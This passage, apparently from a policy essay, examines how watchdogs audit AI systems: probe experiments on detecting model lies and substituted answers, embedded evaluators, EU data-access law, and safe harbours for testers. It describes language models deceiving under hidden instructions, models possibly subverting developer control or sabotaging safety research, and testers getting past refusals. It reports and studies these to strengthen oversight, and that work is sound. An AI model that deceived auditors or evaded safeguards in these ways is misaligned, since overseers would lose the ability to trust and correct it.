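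Claude Haiku 4.5 is a public model, so any watchdog could have tested it, but a tester would have had no particular reason to try that website. The police received the tip, which was marked as spam, but the evidence that Claude sent it was in Anthropic's records. The public knows about the incident only because Anthropic looked through those records and chose to publish what it found.

### An experiment with access, queries and computing power

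These incidents suggest that outsiders need more access, but they don't show what kind or how much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do an auditor's job. They varied three things together: how much of the tested model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had, measured by the probe's size.

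The probe received only the model's answer at the lowest level of access. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations. These were added one by one, starting with the layer nearest the answer and working back. The researchers ran each combination 64 times and repeated the exercise for three tasks.

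The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap:

|E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, A marks which of two groups the person belongs to, and E is the average. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true values.

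In the second task, the probe had to detect when an auditor asks about one case and the company returns the model's better-looking response to a different case. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small models. They made the cheating hard to spot by choosing a substitute that closely resembled the original case and got a similarly confident answer.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models whose developers have released the weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The researchers used existing transcripts in which a model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

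For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More queries | More access to the model | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
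| Detecting substituted answers | Little gain beyond about 100 queries | Score rises by about 0.19 | Little gain |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.06–0.17 | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then barely at all | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

Access made little difference to the fairness estimates because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and anyone who can ask questions can see the answers. The main difficulty is asking enough of them. For the lending model above, with 50 applicants from each group, the usual 95% margin of error is

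1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.19

which is larger than the gap itself. With 5,000 applicants from each group it falls to about 0.02.

For substituted answers, the probe scored 0.50 when it saw only the model's final answers, however many queries it made, because the substitute was a plausible answer. Full access raised the score to about 0.69 on average, still far from reliable. The hidden layer nearest the question helped noticeably, probably because it kept traces of which case the model had actually processed.

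An easier defence against this kind of cheating is for a watchdog to ask the same questions through ordinary accounts that the company does not know belong to testers, then compare the answers with those given to the company's official auditors. The experiment did not test this defence.

In detecting lies, access to one hidden layer made up for having far fewer transcripts. The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98.

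But the probe was much worse at detecting kinds of lie it hadn't seen in training. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gave a different answer than it did in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made detection of unseen kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the quirks of the kind it was trained on. An auditor looking for deception in a new model can't know in advance what kind to train for, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how well such a detector would work in practice.

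Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent every audit. The first two used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data. A chatbot's fairness is harder to measure because someone first has to decide how to score its free-text answers. The third task used language models of realistic size, but they were smaller than the leading companies' best, and the lies came from a benchmark. The researchers also needed the right answers to train the probes, and a real auditor often doesn't have them. But with a better method, auditors might exceed these scores using the same resources.

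### Whether black-box access is enough

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The experiment supports them on lies and substituted answers, but much less on fairness. It also did not test much of their case. They wanted auditors to be able to attack a model using its weights and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, but the experiment's probes could only read the model's calculations. The finding that extra access soon stops helping may therefore not apply to the strongest forms of white-box access. Goyal and colleagues themselves cite an earlier contest in which researchers with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not.

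Most of the watchdogs' chatbot tests measure answers, so they resemble the fairness task. A group that wants a better estimate of how often a chatbot gets voting rules wrong should try more varied questions before seeking access to the model's weights.

Settling other disputes requires records that neither more queries nor the model's weights would supply. Common Sense Media could not find out how many alerts OpenAI had sent to parents, and nobody outside xAI could count the sexualised images that people made in Grok's private app. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model or inspect its weights, but they learned a great deal from its transcripts. Casper and colleagues had included such material in what they called outside-the-box access. This kind of access has received less attention than access to model internals, but it is probably more important for studying behaviour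 after release.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors should get deep and secure access to non-public information about the most advanced AI systems. The auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Six days spent on one incident would be near the bottom of that scale.

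The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can otherwise mean almost anything. A company that advertised an audit would have to say how thorough it was. But the proposal is not law, so a company can still refuse an audit or choose the least demanding one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 several leading AI companies called for outside organisations to place evaluators inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control, several evaluators with different views, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They would let companies redact sensitive material, but only for a limited time. They also said embedding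 should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But in private, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off reports by new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports, and said evaluators can tell readers when it has cut a lot.

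Anthropic's exception is hard to justify. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but the company could correct those by commenting on a draft. The right to sign off a report also lets the company block it, and a new firm that hopes for more work is the least likely to object.

By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements, among others:

| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
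| Anthropic | METR | Six staff assess the risks of Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| OpenAI | METR | Staff look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
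| OpenAI | Goodfire | Staff analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and correct training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

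OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems right both to credit OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to and to agree that it has not kept Altman's promise.

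Apollo Research's publication terms are better than those METR had in June. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then say how the redactions affect those conclusions.

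The rules on interviews are a weaker point. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but a worried employee's account may never reach the public.

The evaluators differ in how independent they are. Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned about dangerous AI. Such ties are a good reason to follow the open letter's advice and choose evaluators who disagree with one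 another.

Companies also decide which outside testers get access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute that September. In the same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI.

The main limitation for watchdogs is that OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. None of the company's four evaluators has announced plans to examine whether ChatGPT alerts parents, gives voters the right deadline or treats conservatives fairly. These evaluators may find dangers that a watchdog never could, but they don't do most of the work that watchdogs do.

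### Secrecy, privacy and security

Companies give three main reasons for restricting access, and each has some merit.

The first is trade secrets. Reuters' sources said the companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, and have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring them from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable for training methods, which ordinary customers never see. It is less convincing for a model's answers, which paying customers can already use to copy some of its abilities. A ban on working at two companies at once would also weaken evaluations, because an evaluator who has seen only one company cannot tell whether its practices are unusually poor.

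Reuters also reports that secret material can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions. For example, some secret details of how OpenAI had trained its research model might have helped readers understand why the agents behaved as they did. An evaluator can still publish a conclusion and say that the supporting evidence is secret. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, so this works well only if the company did not choose the evaluator and cannot dismiss it.

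Privacy matters most for anyone studying released products, because the best evidence is in real people's conversations. The open letter accepts that embedded evaluators should not have free access to customers' sensitive data. But many useful questions can be answered with numbers, such as how many parental alerts a company sent last month. The company could run an evaluator's search on its own records and return only the totals, and the evaluator could check the method without reading anyone's chats. This would not satisfy someone who suspected the company of altering the records, but it would be much better than having no figures.

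Security is the best argument for delaying publication. A report that explains how to get round a safeguard can help attackers until the company fixes the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing finding secret by never finishing the fix.

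All three concerns are stronger objections to publishing raw material than to showing it to a trusted outsider. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by requiring evaluators to work on company premises, using company equipment. None of the concerns justifies a company cutting a finding because it is embarrassing, or hiding that it made cuts.

### Taking part in a test and controlling it

A company can give an evaluator generous access and still control the evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. It covers who controls an evaluation, on what terms the evaluator gets its resources, whether those resources are good enough, and whether the evaluator could choose its own targets, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

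The framework divides power into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. An evaluator can have one without the other.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the report. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and no document shows that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya may therefore have been unable to repeat the test or run a different one. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the infrastructure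 achieved at most partial independence.

Twelve projects are a small sample, and published documents may leave out work that an institute did. The framework also treats a charitable grant as something the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. But an evaluator that needs another grant next year may still avoid upsetting the funder.

The distinction between the two kinds of authority is still useful. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outsiders had considerable influence over the questions, but OpenAI supplied the data, the computing power and even the model that read the transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the investigation would have ended after two days.

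A watchdog that tests ChatGPT through ordinary accounts sees far less, but it chooses its own questions, can test whenever it likes and doesn't need OpenAI's approval to publish. Its weakness is that OpenAI can close its accounts.

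## Legal rights for watchdogs: data, complaints and protection from reprisal

Some laws and proposals would make watchdogs less dependent on companies' goodwill. They would require companies to hand over data, require regulators to answer complaints, or protect testers from bans and lawsuits. The European Union has gone furthest, mainly on data access.

### Data under the EU's Digital Services Act

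Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Non-profit groups and academics can apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts and how many people saw them. Only "vetted" researchers, approved by a national regulator, can request non-public data, such as internal moderation guidelines. Either way, the research has to concern a systemic risk to the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections or children.

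The rules on non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had still approved none by September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). But two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. These accounts conflict, and AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving any data.

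In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened and learned almost four months later that it had failed five of the seven criteria. Its members worked full time at two Dutch universities, but it had not proved that they were researchers because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides on applications for TikTok data. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

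Few watchdogs have such staff, and most could not apply anyway. According to Bruns's notes, only researchers at academic institutions qualify. The Act's definition is slightly wider and includes non-profit bodies whose main aim is scientific research, but a campaign group would struggle to meet it. Its best option is to find a university partner. Even after a regulator approves a request, the platform can ask for changes and then for mediation, as Tech Policy Press explains.

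Watchdogs have done better with public data, though the Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, requested data to look for foreign interference and coordinated fake accounts before Hungary's election in April 2026. X rejected the request on 12 December 2025, according to the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026), and the group sued five days later. It had lost an earlier case against X because it waited too long.

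In February the court ordered X to provide the data until the end of June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, write that X had called the group "an activist organization with political objectives" and argued that only individuals could count as researchers. The court rejected both arguments. It also held that researchers can enforce the right themselves, much as American viewers won standing against WLBT. Under the ruling, they can sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive.

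Alvarado Rincón and colleagues work for the two organisations behind the case, but they acknowledge that other German courts need not follow the ruling. Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that the EU courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that the decision stops platforms from using high prices to keep researchers out, rejecting them because of their affiliation or banning scraping by contract. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, although a board of national regulators considered it insufficient. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services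 Act* (2026).

X promised to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. It had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) for roughly that kind of scraping. But X did not promise to stop blocking researchers by technical means (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If X wins, the Commission will have much less power to enforce the plan.

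The data that platforms give researchers can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users during two elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49% of the posts because their accounts had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sent to users' browsers. The information missing from the two tools included labels for AI content and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. The researchers found these gaps only because they had collected the data themselves.

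### What the data rules cover at ChatGPT

In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Its search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT's strictest duties under the Act, including data access, start in January 2027. No other stand-alone chatbot has been designated, but the Act already covers X, where Grok's public replies appear, and Google Search, which shows Google's AI summaries.

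It's unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Harm to children is one of the listed risks, so if the Commission agrees, a vetted researcher could ask how many alerts OpenAI sends to European parents, the figure Common Sense Media could not obtain.

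But Common Sense Media probably could not make that request itself. Non-profit groups have a right only to public data, which on social media is valuable enough to sue over. ChatGPT has little public data because conversations are private, and almost everything a watchdog would want from a chatbot is reserved for vetted researchers.

### Complaints that someone has to consider

Rights to complain are easier to use than rights to data, but they differ in who can use them and what a complainant gets in return:

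| Right | Who can use it | What they get | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted flagger status, under the Digital Services Act | Bodies that a national regulator has approved as expert, accurate and independent of platforms | Priority for their reports of illegal content | The platform |
| Super-complaint, under the UK's Online Safety Act | Independent expert bodies that represent users or the public | A response, usually within 90 days if the complaint is admissible | Ofcom |
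| Complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Anyone | An assurance that the authority will take it into account | The authority supervising the AI system |

A trusted flagger can make a platform review a report quickly, but the platform still decides whether to remove the content. The status covers only illegal content, so it doesn't help with a chatbot answer that is lawful but dangerous. Public bodies can also hold the status. Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act* records that the Irish regulator approved the Central Bank of Ireland as a trusted flagger.

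The rule on trusted flaggers binds platforms but not search engines, so whether it applies to ChatGPT depends partly on how the Commission classifies the service. A flagger could demand priority for an illegal image that Grok posted on X, but not for one that ChatGPT made in a private conversation. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT should count as both a search engine and a platform, which would strengthen the case for applying the rule to it.

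Official status does not protect a group from foreign governments. In June 2025, Germany gave trusted flagger status to HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. Six months later, the United States imposed visa bans on HateAid's two leaders in the same round as CCDH's chief executive.

Super-complaints are meant for problems wider than a single post. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) says they concern features or conduct that create a material risk of significant harm, including harm to freedom of expression. The system began on 1 January 2026, and in July Ofcom said in response to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had received no super-complaints.

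One reason may be the work involved. Ofcom has no list of approved complainants, so a group has to prove its eligibility with each complaint, and Digital Policy Alert reports that this assessment can take 30 days. A group complaining about one company also has to explain why the issue is particularly important or affects a great many people. Groups may also not need the procedure when a scandal is already public. Ofcom opened its investigation of Grok's images within days of the first reports, without a super-complaint.

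Britain's older super-complaint system, for consumer markets, suggests that such complaints can work for slower problems. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice used one to challenge the sale of payment protection insurance. The resulting investigations took years but led to restrictions on how lenders could sell it. An AI watchdog would face a further obstacle, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. The government has proposed closing this gap for illegal content, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

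Article 85 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It lets people and organisations complain without showing expertise, standing or injury, but it does not entitle them to a decision. The Digital Services Act has a better complaint procedure for users and the groups that represent them, because it entitles them to be heard and to receive updates on their case.

The 2026 amendments also left fewer grounds for complaint under Article 85 for now. They postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A watchdog can already complain about a practice that the Act bans, or about a chatbot that does not tell people they are talking to a machine. The Commission's AI Office can supervise chatbots that run on their developer's own model, such as ChatGPT. No result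 of an Article 85 complaint appears to be public yet.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's safety framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026) and then follow it. Using only public documents, a watchdog group can compare the framework with what the company says about each new model. The law doesn't give watchdogs a right to data or to a reply.

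In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework required these safeguards in case such models deceived people or sabotaged safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had given that rating.

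OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests showed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on substitute tests.

OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but the timing of its clarification makes that harder to believe. A company that explains an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces a release can choose the explanation that permits the release. The Midas Project was right that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on the wording and on tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

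Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. No enforcement action appears to have followed. OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025 but asked in August 2026 for it to go further.

The law covers little of what watchdogs test in everyday products. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a company's framework need not mention parental alerts or voting deadlines. It also lets companies choose their own promises and change them, provided they publish and justify the change. A strict law of this kind can therefore reward vague promises, which are harder to break.

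### Safe harbours for testers

None of these laws protects a watchdog that opens an account and tests a chatbot. OpenAI's terms of service require accurate registration details and forbid users to bypass safeguards or extract data automatically. A researcher who registers as a 13-year-old and tries to get round a refusal therefore breaks at least two of these terms. Companies usually tolerate this, but in the winter of 2023–24 Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

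In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from closing these testers' accounts, or at least let them appeal to someone independent. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

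Changing the law on hacking or copyright would solve only part of the problem. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt researchers who test AI for bias from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that their difficulties came largely from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not affect.

A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, covers what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It borrows from software security, where companies have long accepted bug reports from outsiders. Testers would use a standard form to state which system they tested and how to reproduce the flaw. Companies would accept reports about any serious flaw, including bias or dangerous advice, and protect the people who send them. A coordinating centre would pass reports to other developers, because a trick that defeats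 one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. CCDH received one reply to 20 reports, which suggests that companies could handle reports much better.

No major developer appears to have adopted either proposal in full. The closest commitment is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their riskiest models and publish the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing personal data. But the promise covers evaluators to whom the company has given access, which may exclude a watchdog using an ordinary account.

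Other schemes are narrower. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can choose to adopt. OpenAI's 2025 reward for defeating ChatGPT's safeguards on biological weapons was open only to approved applicants who signed confidentiality agreements, so it was more like hiring testers than protecting critics. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outsiders.

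The main objection to a safe harbour is that malicious users would claim its protection. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a weapon can say afterwards that they were testing it, and their requests may look identical to a real tester's. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, such as reporting the flaw promptly and not spreading dangerous results. The company could still sue or ban anyone who didn't meet those conditions. Criminals already ignore terms of service, so the terms mostly deter people who want to obey them.

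This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the tester's conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off a user who may be dangerous. Testers could register in advance, but then the company would know which accounts to treat carefully, and the test would no longer show what ordinary users get. It would be better if a university or another third party kept a confidential list of test accounts and revealed that an account was on it only when the company banned that account. The company could still stop a suspicious conversation immediately, and a genuine tester would get the account back.

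A company's promise also does not bind governments or change the criminal law. For example, making sexual images of children is a crime even for someone testing an image generator. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised bodies, including AI developers and child protection charities, run such tests legally.

### Who accredits watchdogs, and who pays them

Someone has to decide which testers qualify for authorisation. Raji and colleagues recommended a national board to oversee and accredit AI auditors. Accreditation would stop companies from choosing only friendly evaluators and give them less reason to refuse access on security grounds. The EU's vetted researchers and trusted flaggers are already accredited in this sense.

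Officials could accredit their allies and exclude their critics. The FTC could have done more damage to Media Matters if it had also had the power to decide who may test AI. Companies would also press for narrow criteria, as X did when it tried to disqualify Democracy Reporting International for being political.

Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, and the Berlin ruling shows that a court can apply such criteria to an unpopular group. The most important safeguard is to use accreditation only to grant extra rights, such as access to confidential records. Testing a public chatbot from an ordinary account should not require anyone's approval. A group that lost its accreditation would lose access to some evidence but could keep working.

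Funding raises the same problem. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), the UK's rules on super-complaints let eligible groups take money from companies that Ofcom regulates, or involve those companies' representatives in their governance, if they have suitable ways of staying independent. A compulsory levy would be safer, because a company could not withdraw its share after a critical report. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling operators' voluntary donations for research, prevention and treatment with a compulsory levy that public bodies distribute.

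The Digital Services Act already makes very large platforms pay an annual supervisory fee, but the money goes to the Commission. The Act caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit, so a company that reports a loss can owe nothing. That would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI developers, some of which have lost billions of dollars while growing quickly. A levy based on revenue would avoid it. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees and won in September 2025 because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

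A levy makes watchdogs depend on whoever distributes the money instead of on companies. The United States created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to keep politicians at a distance from the stations it funded. In July 2025, after President Trump accused public broadcasters of bias, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation, which then began to shut down. Multi-year grants would delay such a cut but could not prevent it. Watchdogs would be safer with a mixture of levy money, foundation grants and small donations, so that no single funder could close them.
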